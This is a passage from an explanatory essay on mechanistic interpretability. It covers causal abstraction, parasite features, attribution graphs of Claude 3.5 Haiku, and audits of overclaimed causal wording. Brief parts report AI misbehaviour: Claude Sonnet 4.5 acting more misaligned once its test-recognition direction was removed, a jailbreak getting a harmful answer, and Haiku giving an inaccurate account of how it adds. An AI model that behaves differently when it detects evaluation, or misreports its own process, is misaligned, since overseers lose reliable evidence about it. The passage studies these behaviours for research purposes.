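2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
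3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the translation layer by layer. Because the activations identify the input, the translation can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from them. It puts that value in one coordinate and the remaining information in the spare ones. When a researcher swaps the value, the reverse translation in effect runs the algorithm: it uses the coordinates to compute what the algorithm would now output, then selects activations that make the network give that output.

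The six-neuron network shows why the second condition matters. Its second layer has the same activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no translation could give the value of a AND NOT b from those activations.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such translations for Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like those in the GPT-2 study. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a neural network as the translation, interchange accuracy reached 100% in untrained models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so they don't meet the fifth condition. With a rotation as the translation, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's success at the task.

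When Sutter and colleagues tested one translation on names it had not seen in training, its accuracy was low. In another experiment, on a simpler network, accuracy for one algorithm stayed around 50% even with the more powerful translations. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that researchers can find it or that it will work on new inputs. Still, because an untrained model can get a perfect score, the score alone is no evidence that a network has learned the algorithm.

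### Rocks and walls

Philosophers encountered this problem long before neural networks became common. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton, a simple model of a computer that moves from one state to the next, because the rock's successive physical states can be paired with the automaton's states. John Searle argued in 1992 that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the right form. If they are right, we learn almost nothing about a brain from the fact that it computes.

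The usual reply is that the pairing covers only what happened. If someone had pressed a different key, a real word processor would have shown a different letter, but the pairing doesn't specify what the rock would have done. The philosopher David Chalmers added that each part of a computation's state needs its own counterpart in the physical system, and that the causal relations between the counterparts must match those between the parts. Causal abstraction makes these requirements precise.

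Sutter and colleagues' theorem is harder to answer because their translations satisfy the demands. Geiger, Harding and Icard call it an even stronger triviality argument. Other philosophers would add a condition, for example that only certain kinds of physical state can count as parts, or that a system computes only if its states represent something.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the theorem can also be good news. It gives a method for controlling a network through variables that people understand, such as "same shape", and for answering questions about what would happen if things were different. On the interventionist theory of causation, a good explanation lets us do both. They accept that the method may be too complicated for anyone to use.

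This reply is unconvincing for the most extreme translations. A device could work out the answer to a sum and then force a calculator to display it. That would give the device's owner full control over the display, but it wouldn't explain how the calculator adds on its own.

### Limits on the translation

The most obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. Many researchers already assume that networks represent information along directions in their activations. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers had found causal variables in small networks that required more complicated translations, but none in large pretrained language models. Sutter and colleagues lean toward rotations because their accuracy follows the model's performance, but admit they can't formally justify the preference.

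Simple translations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Let g be its activation, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let n be an activation that controls the verb, −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". "Man" and "woman" are both singular, so n is −1 for each.

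A researcher can use a linear change of variables to describe these activations by g and z = g + n instead of g and n. Then z is −2 for "man" and 0 for "woman". If the researcher copies z from the "woman" run into the "man" run and leaves g at −1, n must become 1, and the model outputs "The man are". Gender appears to control the verb only because of the researcher's choice of variables.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call z a parasite feature. They proved that linear translations can produce such features whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found such features in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, where they trained a translation, slightly more flexible than a rotation, under which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb from singular to plural.

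The other example from Sutter, Yao and colleagues is a more plausible hypothesis than gender controlling the verb. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one, and "MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" had proposed that a language model might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a variable that seemed to record the carry. Copying its value from a sum without a carry, such as 18 + 11, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps often worked. But when they removed the two dimensions that the translation used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The same signal could also shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do.

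Self-repair might have hidden the loss, so the removal does not prove that the model never uses these dimensions. But the swaps alone would have given a misleadingly good result.

### Equivalence and new inputs

Another remedy is to stop counting variants as separate explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its method compares networks without describing the algorithm they share. On indirect-object sentences, its scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and only 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that models in each family share a circuit and that the two families' circuits differ.

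However, the researchers needed those earlier circuits to apply the method, because they made variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit. If the circuit is wrong, the variants may be wrong too.

Grouping removes duplicates such as "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", but it can leave more than one account. The not-both account and the one-sided account both fit the six-neuron network, but they are not equivalent. A three-neuron network with s = f(a + b), t = f(a + b − 1) and y = f(s − 2t) fits the not-both account but not the one-sided one, because none of its neurons distinguishes a from b.

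Geiger, Harding and Icard put most weight on generalisation. If a child solves the picture task by comparing each pair, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Similarly, if a model compares numbers to decide whether a price lies in a certain range, the variables that researchers find using prices in Canadian dollars should help predict its answers in Turkish lira. Huang and colleagues (2025), using only linear translations, found that such variables help predict how models behave on changed versions of a task.

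This test would catch the translations that failed on unfamiliar names. But the new inputs have to differ in kind from the old ones. Sutter, Yao and colleagues evaluated their parasite features on examples held back from training, and the features still worked. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the model uses a variable when nobody intervenes.

### Several true accounts, or none

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms for the same behaviour, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition the not-both and one-sided accounts are incompatible, even though both describe how the six-neuron network works. The first layer separates "a only", "b only" and "both", and the second layer then forms "at least one". The accounts describe different stages, so a complete account includes both, and either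 is wrong only if it is presented as the whole mechanism.

If two circuits can each compute XOR alone, the intact network may still use both, just as an animal can live with one kidney but uses both. The 85 sufficient circuits are therefore not necessarily rival mechanisms, but finding so many does count against calling any one of them "the circuit", as many papers do.

Other accounts conflict. The mismatch and not-both accounts predict different results for the same swap, so at most one can be right, and the swap shows which. The Clock and the Pizza also made different predictions, so researchers could test them. An account that uses a parasite feature or an extremely flexible translation may describe nothing that the network does, because the researcher's translation supplies the missing step.

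So non-uniqueness doesn't rule out every how-actually claim, but it does mean that a perfect score on one kind of test isn't enough to establish one. To show that an account describes the actual mechanism, researchers also have to look for other accounts that pass the same test, find out whether they conflict, and run experiments for which they predict different results.

Méloux and colleagues mention a more relaxed view, that an explanation only needs to be useful for prediction or control. They also point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If two accounts of a network predicted the same result for every possible intervention, it would be hard to say what made one of them false, but most published tests try only a small fraction of the possible interventions.

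### Fifty networks with the same wiring

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) examined a similar problem in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model has 64 types of cell, connected according to a map of real fly neurons. Other researchers had trained 50 versions of it to detect motion. All have the same wiring, but training gave them different connection strengths.

In flies, cells called T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion. When Dhawan silenced these cells in the model, 40 of the 50 networks could reproduce their normal response on at most two of eight test clips, but two networks did so on six. Silencing the cells also removed some of the direct input to the model's output stage, so not all of the failures are evidence about the circuit. Dhawan then searched for small sets of cell types that would preserve most of the direction tuning of T4 and T5, and found them in 25 of the 50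 networks. One cell type, Mi1, was in all 25 sets, but the others varied. The search added cell types one at a time and stopped after 15, so it could have missed sets that work in the remaining networks.

The answer also depended on whether the circuit was described by its cell types or by its connections. In each of six networks, four to nine added cell types were enough, while describing the same circuit by its connections took 13 to 31 connections. When Dhawan also required the cells' responses to have roughly their normal strength, as well as the right direction, only two of the six sets of cell types still passed.

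The kind of intervention mattered too. Dhawan estimated the importance of each connection with a fast approximation, then measured the effect of replacing the connection's signal with an average one. The correlation between estimate and measurement was 0.87 when the approximation was based on the same replacement, and 0.13 when it was based on deleting the connection.

Most of this variation is between networks, unlike the variation in the XOR search. Two networks with the same wiring may have different mechanisms, so an account of how one actually works can be false of the other. Dhawan concludes that a claim about a mechanism should state the trained network, the intervention and the unit of description it applies to.

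## Attribution graphs of a Claude model

Dhawan could describe circuits by their cell types because biologists had already identified those types. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a large language model, and many of its neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic therefore trained a second network to find more useful parts, called features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to the model's answer and their effects on one another.

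Lindsey and colleagues describe their goal as reverse engineering. They use their graphs to make claims about parts and causes, so the work also fits the causal-mechanistic reading of "mechanistic" if those parts and causes belong to Haiku. This is hard to establish because each graph describes a substitute for Haiku.

### Features in place of neurons

The method builds on the sparse autoencoder. Given a list of activations x, a sparse autoencoder computes a longer list of feature activations a, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

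a = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = Da

Training adjusts W, b and D to bring x̂ close to x, while a penalty keeps most of the numbers in a at zero. Since the autoencoder can use only a few features for each word, many features come to respond to something people can describe, such as a mention of one city.

A sparse autoencoder breaks down the activations at one point in a model, but not the computation that leads from one point to the next. Ameisen and colleagues instead used a transcoder, which takes the input to a layer's MLP (its block of ordinary neurons) and predicts the MLP's output. In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer m is

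ŷₘ = D₁ₘa₁ + D₂ₘa₂ + … + Dₘₘaₘ

where a₁ holds the activations of the features in layer 1, and D₁ₘ holds the weights from those features to the output of layer m.

A replacement model uses these features in place of all the MLPs and keeps the original attention heads. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for a smaller research model with 18 layers.

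Ameisen and colleagues also checked how often the 18-layer model and its replacement chose the same next token. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The two models agreed on 50% of these prompts, but this figure was not measured on Haiku.

This check is a form of recomposition, like the hand-built network in the curve study. The reassembled parts gave a different answer half the time, so the features cannot fully account for what the MLPs do.

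### A graph for a single prompt

To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly on that prompt. They run the original model, measure how far each predicted MLP output is from the real one, and add the difference back as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement must then give the same answer as the original, however inaccurate its predictions were, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

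With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on the input to another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If feature s has an activation of 3 and the weight from s to t is 0.5, the edge between them has a value of 1.5. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Error terms are nodes with no incoming edges, because the method can't explain where they come from.

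Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then label the remaining features, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and manually combine those with similar roles. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but in a prompt that asks for an acronym they all contribute the letter D.

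The phenomenon to be explained, why the model produced a particular token after a particular prompt, is very narrow. But it is at least well specified, unlike "indirect object identification" in the GPT-2 study.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

After the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. Addition suits the method unusually well because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record exactly when each feature responded. They describe the following steps:

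1. Features at the two numbers record their last digits and their approximate sizes.
2. One group of features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It activates features for sums that end in 5.
3. Other features respond to a number near 36 plus a number near 60. They activate a feature for sums near 92.
4. Later features combine these results. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

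Ameisen and colleagues call the features that respond to particular pairs of inputs, such as 6 and 9, lookup-table features. They also explain why the network needs them. Before the threshold is applied by f, a feature's input is one amount g that depends on the first number plus another amount h that depends on the second. It follows that

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

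If a feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are above zero. At least one bracket on the right must then be above zero too, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This means no feature can detect all sums of 5, and only those, in a single step. The argument gives a reason for this part of the organisation that a list of features would not show.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, its answer gave a different method, the one taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a different process. Anthropic similarly notes that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

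### Testing the graph on Haiku itself

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues use it to form hypotheses, which they test on the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, they set groups of features to the negative of their usual values and observed what changed in Haiku.

| Features suppressed | Result in Haiku |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The last-digit path weakens and the approximate path stays mostly intact. The answer becomes 98. |
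| "Ends in 9" | The same path weakens. The answer becomes 91. |
| Approximate size of either number | The approximate path weakens and the last-digit path is unaffected. |
| Lookup-table features for 6 and 9 | The model spreads its predictions over a range of about 5. |

These results support the claim that the two paths are largely separate, but they are weaker evidence about what happens within each path. The answer 98 ends in the same digit as 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had replaced the 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

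The lookup-table feature also responds in some academic citations, which provided a better test because they don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku has to predict the year, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Knowing the feature's causal role let them predict the result in a new setting, which was impossible with the "Donkey Kong transistors".

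Other tests are easier to pass than they seem, because the researchers keep attention fixed and overwrite the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on another agrees with the graph almost automatically. The effects after that layer, especially on the answer, are the informative results. The researchers also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

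The strength of the interventions is another concern. To suppress features, the researchers often had to set them to negative values, which these features never have in normal use. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal level. Craver and colleagues' revised test requires a component's activity to be in an overlapping range across experiments, and these interventions don't meet that condition. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they needed such strong interventions because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

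### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a line ending in "grab it", and Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

They tested this by changing the features in Haiku. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line ending in "habit", and adding a feature for "green" could make the line end in "green". Changing the same features at other positions did not have this effect. The "rabbit" features also influenced the middle of the line. They activated features that usually precede comparisons, which favoured the word "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the "rabbit" or "green" features made the line end in that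 word 70% of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a future rhyme in only about half the poems they studied. Either Claude Haiku does not always choose a rhyme in advance, or the replacement model lacks features for some of the rhyming words.

### How often the method gives insight

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, based on their own judgement, that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are all successes. They say that even these examples cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

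Broader tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes to the 18-layer model and its replacement. One layer later, the two models' activations had shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably with each further layer, so the graphs are more reliable for short chains of effects than for long ones.

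Its largest gap is that it does not explain why the model attends where it does. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that earlier word, although an induction head would explain it. The GPT-2 study's main discovery was how some heads redirect the attention of others, and a graph that treats attention as fixed would leave that out.

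Error terms can also leave a behavior unexplained. When a user disguised a request for malware with misspellings and odd capitals, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

In May 2025 Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of models whose weights are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then collaborated on replications and extensions, which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe. Outsiders can now check how well the method works, but they can't repeat the experiments on Haiku without its weights.

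### Are sparse features real parts?

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed several criteria for distinguishing a mechanism's real parts from convenient fictions. A real part has a stable cluster of properties, scientists can detect it by several independent methods, and they can use it to intervene on other things. Sparse features meet some of these criteria better than others.

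Stability is the hardest requirement for features to meet. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became more specific in larger transcoders, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases from a general one, so a feature for American cities may exclude New York and Los Angeles.

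Leask and colleagues (2025) found evidence that splitting does not end at a set of smallest features. They applied a second sparse autoencoder to the features of the first, and a feature for "Einstein", for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list splitting and instability across seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders. Instability across seeds means that training again from a different random start can produce different features.

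Drawing a single box labelled "say 'during'" implies that something in the model plays this role across contexts, but no single feature does. Pluralism about decomposition doesn't solve this problem, though it allows both "Einstein" and "scientist" to count as parts. The researchers group features by hand to address it, but the members of a group can change with the prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active in all three languages, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs.

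The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is more stable, since it responds to the same pairs of digits in sums and in citations. But the researchers first mistook it for a feature that detects sums ending in 5, because they had looked only at example texts. The forum post *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes checking labels by varying a prompt's context while keeping its concepts the same, which could catch some of these mistakes.

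Some independent evidence supports the addition features. Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons rather than learned features and found similar rules of thumb for arithmetic in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, found that language models represent numbers partly by waves, much like the network that learned modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues think the two descriptions largely agree, although some of Haiku's features, such as one for sums that begin with 95, don't fit the waves. For most other features, the only evidence comes from sparse methods. When two sparse autoencoders find the same feature, the results are not really independent, because both methods assume that few features are active at once.

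Intervention evidence is strongest for features. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses are only to the bridge. When Anthropic's researchers held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses the feature and that the feature is not merely correlated with the bridge.

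But parasite features can also change a model's output, so a successful intervention is not enough to show that a feature is a part. Researchers have to judge each feature on its own evidence. The lookup-table feature meets all three of Craver's marks fairly well, the "rabbit" features have good support from interventions, and a single "say 'during'" feature does not seem to exist.

### Mapping a substitute onto the original

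In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver proposed that the variables in an explanatory model in neuroscience must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the target mechanism, and that the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations in it. A model that doesn't meet this requirement may only imitate its target. Craver gives the example of multiplying with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. The sticks give the right products, but most people don't multiply that way.

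An attribution graph easily satisfies the requirement for the corrected replacement model, because the researchers calculated the nodes and edges from that model. But Haiku is the target that matters, and the graph corresponds to it only partly. A feature corresponds to something in Haiku because its activation depends on a pattern in Haiku's real activations. An error node represents whatever the features missed, which is not an identifiable part of Haiku.

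The edges are a greater problem. Ameisen and colleagues had the 18-layer model complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to...". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path in which Copenhagen features activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer method replaced these with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but they acknowledge that its causal structure differs from the original model's.

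Some of this simplification is harmless. But in the graph with separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also appeared to reinforce each other as the computation proceeded. If the original model does this, the shorter graph leaves out a causal relation, and anyone who used it to predict the effect of an intervention in a middle layer could get the wrong result.

The mapping requirement is therefore best applied to one connection at a time, testing each with an experiment on the original model. Barez and colleagues still list proxy fidelity among the field's open problems.

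Egan rejects the requirement itself. In her view, a theory can explain a cognitive ability by identifying the mathematical function a system computes and showing how computing it amounts to exercising that ability in the system's normal environment. The explanation can succeed before anyone knows the underlying mechanism. This may be a good defence of the claim that Haiku adds, but not of an attribution graph, which also describes the steps by which Haiku adds and may describe them inaccurately.

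### What the experiments establish

The account of Haiku is a mixture of how-actually claims, how-possibly claims and gaps.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of 36 + 59 along largely separate paths | How-actually, in outline | Suppressing one path in Haiku leaves the other mostly intact |
| The feature for 6 and 9 helps determine the last digit | How-actually | Researchers mapped its responses to 10,000 sums, and replacing it changed a predicted year as expected |
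| "Rabbit" features at the line break influence the second line | How-actually, for this couplet | Suppressing them in Haiku changes the ending and the words before it |
| An edge that nobody has tested in Haiku does what the graph shows | How-possibly | The edge belongs to the replacement, which may work differently |
| Attention brings the right information to the equals sign or the end of the line | Sketch | The method takes the attention weights as given |
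| Error nodes contribute to the answer | Sketch | Nobody knows what computation they stand for |

Craver also recognises how-plausibly models, which fit what scientists know about a mechanism but may still be wrong. Many untested edges are probably of this kind, given the correlation of 0.72 between predicted and actual effects. One can't tell where a model falls on this scale by looking at the model alone, as Weiskopf points out, so a misleading graph may look as convincing as an accurate one.

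### What the word "planning" adds

Lindsey and colleagues say that Haiku plans its rhymes. Their causal claim is that features for "rabbit" are active at the line break and affect the words that follow. They also use "planning" to cover two other results, that Haiku has more than one candidate for the ending and that the chosen ending influences the words leading up to it. All three are claims about how the model's parts are organised. The researchers have some experimental support for each, so their account can remain mechanistic while using a mental word.

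The explanation would stop being mechanistic if "planning" were used as a filler term in place of the details, as in "Haiku rhymes because it plans". The word is harmless as a name for steps that the researchers describe separately, but it doesn't explain what their account of attention leaves out.

The word also describes an arrangement better than a component. The "green" feature responds to the word "green" in many ordinary contexts, including misspellings. It serves as a planned word only when it is active at the line break and affects the next line. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, which is the internal activity, from its content, which is what the activity represents. "Green" names the feature's content, while "planned word" describes its causal role in one situation. Labelling it a "planning feature" in a diagram may therefore suggest a specialised part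 that does not exist.

One could also conclude from Haiku's behaviour alone that it plans. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* reports the common objection that this makes mental states abstract objects that cannot influence behaviour. The rhyme experiments avoid this objection because they locate the planned word in particular activations and show that changing those activations changes the line.

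Beckmann and Queloz likewise tie mental words to mechanisms. They distinguish several kinds of understanding, each requiring a different internal organisation, instead of asking whether language models understand at all. They also stress that these models, unlike people, use very different mechanisms in parallel. Haiku's two paths for addition fit this description, as does its answer to a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It reached "Austin" partly by way of "Texas" and partly by a direct shortcut from "Dallas".

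A mental word like "planning" can lead readers to infer more than the experiments support. People who plan can usually compare options against a goal, revise a plan that fails, and plan in many areas of life. A comment on the forum post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* uses the phrase "very, very small scale planning" for a case in which Claude works back from a word only one step ahead. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether Haiku uses the same mechanisms for poems, paragraphs and code.

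A researcher could test some of these implications by waiting until Haiku has settled on "rabbit", then inserting words into the second line that rule out "rabbit" but still allow "habit". If Haiku revises its plans, the "habit" features should replace the "rabbit" features before the last word. If the "rabbit" features stay active and the line ends badly, "planning" would still describe how Haiku prepares a rhyme, but not how it responds when the rhyme no longer fits.

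## Whether published claims match their evidence

Readers of the Haiku study may take "planning" to mean more than the experiments support. Plainer words can also suggest too much. Researchers may write that a layer "encodes" whether a noun is plural when they have only trained a probe to predict this from the layer's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) measured how often such wording goes beyond the evidence, in a pilot study for their position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

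### Pearl's causal ladder

The pilot study rates claims and methods on the causal ladder, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised to classify causal questions. The ladder has three rungs, and each higher one requires stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with a language model that refuses some harmful requests. Let h be the activations in one layer and y be whether the model refuses.

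- Association: researchers only observe. If a linear probe can predict refusal from the layer, then p(y | h) differs from p(y). This shows only that refusal is decodable from the layer.
- Intervention: researchers change something. In activation patching, they replace h with other activations h′ and compare p(y | do(h = h′)) with p(y), where "do" means that they set the value themselves. A difference shows that changing this layer changes how often the model refuses these prompts. Other layers may matter just as much, and the effect may not occur on other prompts.
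- Counterfactual: researchers ask about a single run that has already happened. Suppose a user tricked the model into answering one harmful request. Would the model have refused that request if h had been h′? Patching can address this if researchers apply it to that very prompt and can justify what they hold fixed.

A medical trial can show that a drug lowers the death rate, but nobody can go back and give the drug to a patient who died without it. This gap between interventional and counterfactual evidence is smaller for a neural network, because researchers can rerun the same prompt and change one activation. The gap matters more when the claim is about a concept like "honesty", since researchers must first decide which activations represent it. Joshi and colleagues treat it as an open question under what conditions patching a language model counts as a counterfactual test.

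### The pilot study

Joshi and colleagues chose 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, including conference papers, workshop papers and preprints, to cover the main kinds of method. They did not use a formal sampling scheme. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 then extracted 186 claims from the papers and gave each claim two ratings.

The method rating is the highest rung that the method behind the claim can reach. The claim rating depends on the wording. "Correlates with" counts as association and "mediates" as intervention, while "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" count as counterfactual. The gap between them is

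gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

If a paper patches some attention heads (rung 2) and calls them "the circuit" (rung 3), the gap is 1.

| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One rung | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two rungs | 23 | 12.4% |

The wording went beyond the evidence in 53.5% of claims (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). One claim had no method to rate. Overclaiming was almost equally common in abstracts and in the rest of the papers, so a lack of space doesn't explain it.

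Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then rated the same claims. Joshi and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Alpha was 0.66 for methods but 0.56 for wording, below the researchers' target of 0.6. All seven models gave the same wording rating to only 34% of the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model, and was 42% for Opus 4.5 when it worked from one fixed prompt. The models were trained on similar texts, so they may share mistakes. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections for 16% of them.

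The result depends heavily on how one reads a few common expressions. Joshi and colleagues' instructions for raters put "encodes" on the top rung, so a probing paper that uses the word has a gap of two. But their checklist for authors puts "encodes" on the bottom rung, which would leave the same paper with no gap. "The circuit" is also ambiguous, because it may just mean the circuit that the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional wording like this, the rate fell to 47%.

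A gap doesn't mean that a finding is false. One unnamed paper in the sample describes "fully" reverse engineering an algorithm, which counts as a gap, although several groups have replicated its results. Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

We can't estimate from the pilot what share of the field's claims are too strong, because it covered only 50 selected papers and its raters disagreed so much. Circuit papers had a higher average gap rate than applied papers (64% versus 35%), but with only 16 circuit papers and seven applied ones, the pilot can't establish that circuit papers overstate more. It is better evidence that strong causal wording is common in papers whose methods support only weaker claims, so readers should check a paper's method before relying on its causal wording.

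A second audit, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), checked whether papers state what must be true for an experiment to support its causal claim. Patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. None of the ten papers in the main sample had a section on such assumptions, and eight relied at least partly on a score such as faithfulness instead.

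Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. But they read only abstracts and basic details, which wouldn't normally include one. Some of the main audit's ratings also seem harsh. For example, the audit records no test of the assumptions behind the indirect-object circuit, although Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete and reported the results.

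### From a measurement to a mechanism

The ladder puts all interventions on one rung, although they can establish very different things. Removing a "Donkey Kong transistor" and patching the path from a name mover to the output are both interventions, but only the second helped to show what a part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, by Hu and colleagues, makes finer distinctions, describing six questions researchers have to settle to get from a first result to a mechanism.

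| Step | What researchers have to find out |
|---|---|
| Measurement | How much the result depends on the method that produced it |
| Explanatory object | Whether neurons, features, circuits or larger patterns are the right units for this behaviour |
| Use of information | Whether later computation relies on the information they found |
| Causal role | What operation each part performs |
| Organisation | How the parts and their roles depend on one another |
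| Invariance | What stays the same across conditions and separately trained networks |

In a well-known 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance, found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in neural networks. In one demonstration, a probe could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of a language model with random weights. The paper recommends also applying an interpretability method to a randomised network, to check whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result.

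Information can also be present without being useful to the system. Neuroscientists can use activity in many parts of the visual system to tell what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object.

After the last step, researchers may need to return to an earlier one. For example, sparse features can be unstable across training runs while the larger subspaces they occupy stay much the same. In that case, the subspaces may be better units of analysis than the features.

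Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed more misaligned behaviour once researchers subtracted the direction that tracked its recognition of tests, illustrates how far a useful finding can get. One can take it through the steps:

1. For measurement, the relevant comparison is with other directions. Subtracting a random direction of the same size should have a smaller effect.
2. The proposed object is a single direction. It could turn out to be part of a larger pattern.
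3. The change in behaviour is evidence that the model uses what the direction carries. The evidence is incomplete, because a direction can combine several concepts, and subtracting it changes all of them.
4. The finding stops at causal role. It does not show which components write to the direction, which ones read from it, or what they do with the information.

Joshi and colleagues say that steering results of this kind identify a control handle. Many ablation studies go no further, and self-repair can even hide a component's importance. The indirect-object study went further by assigning roles to most of its heads and tracing many of the connections between them.

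### Choosing between explanations

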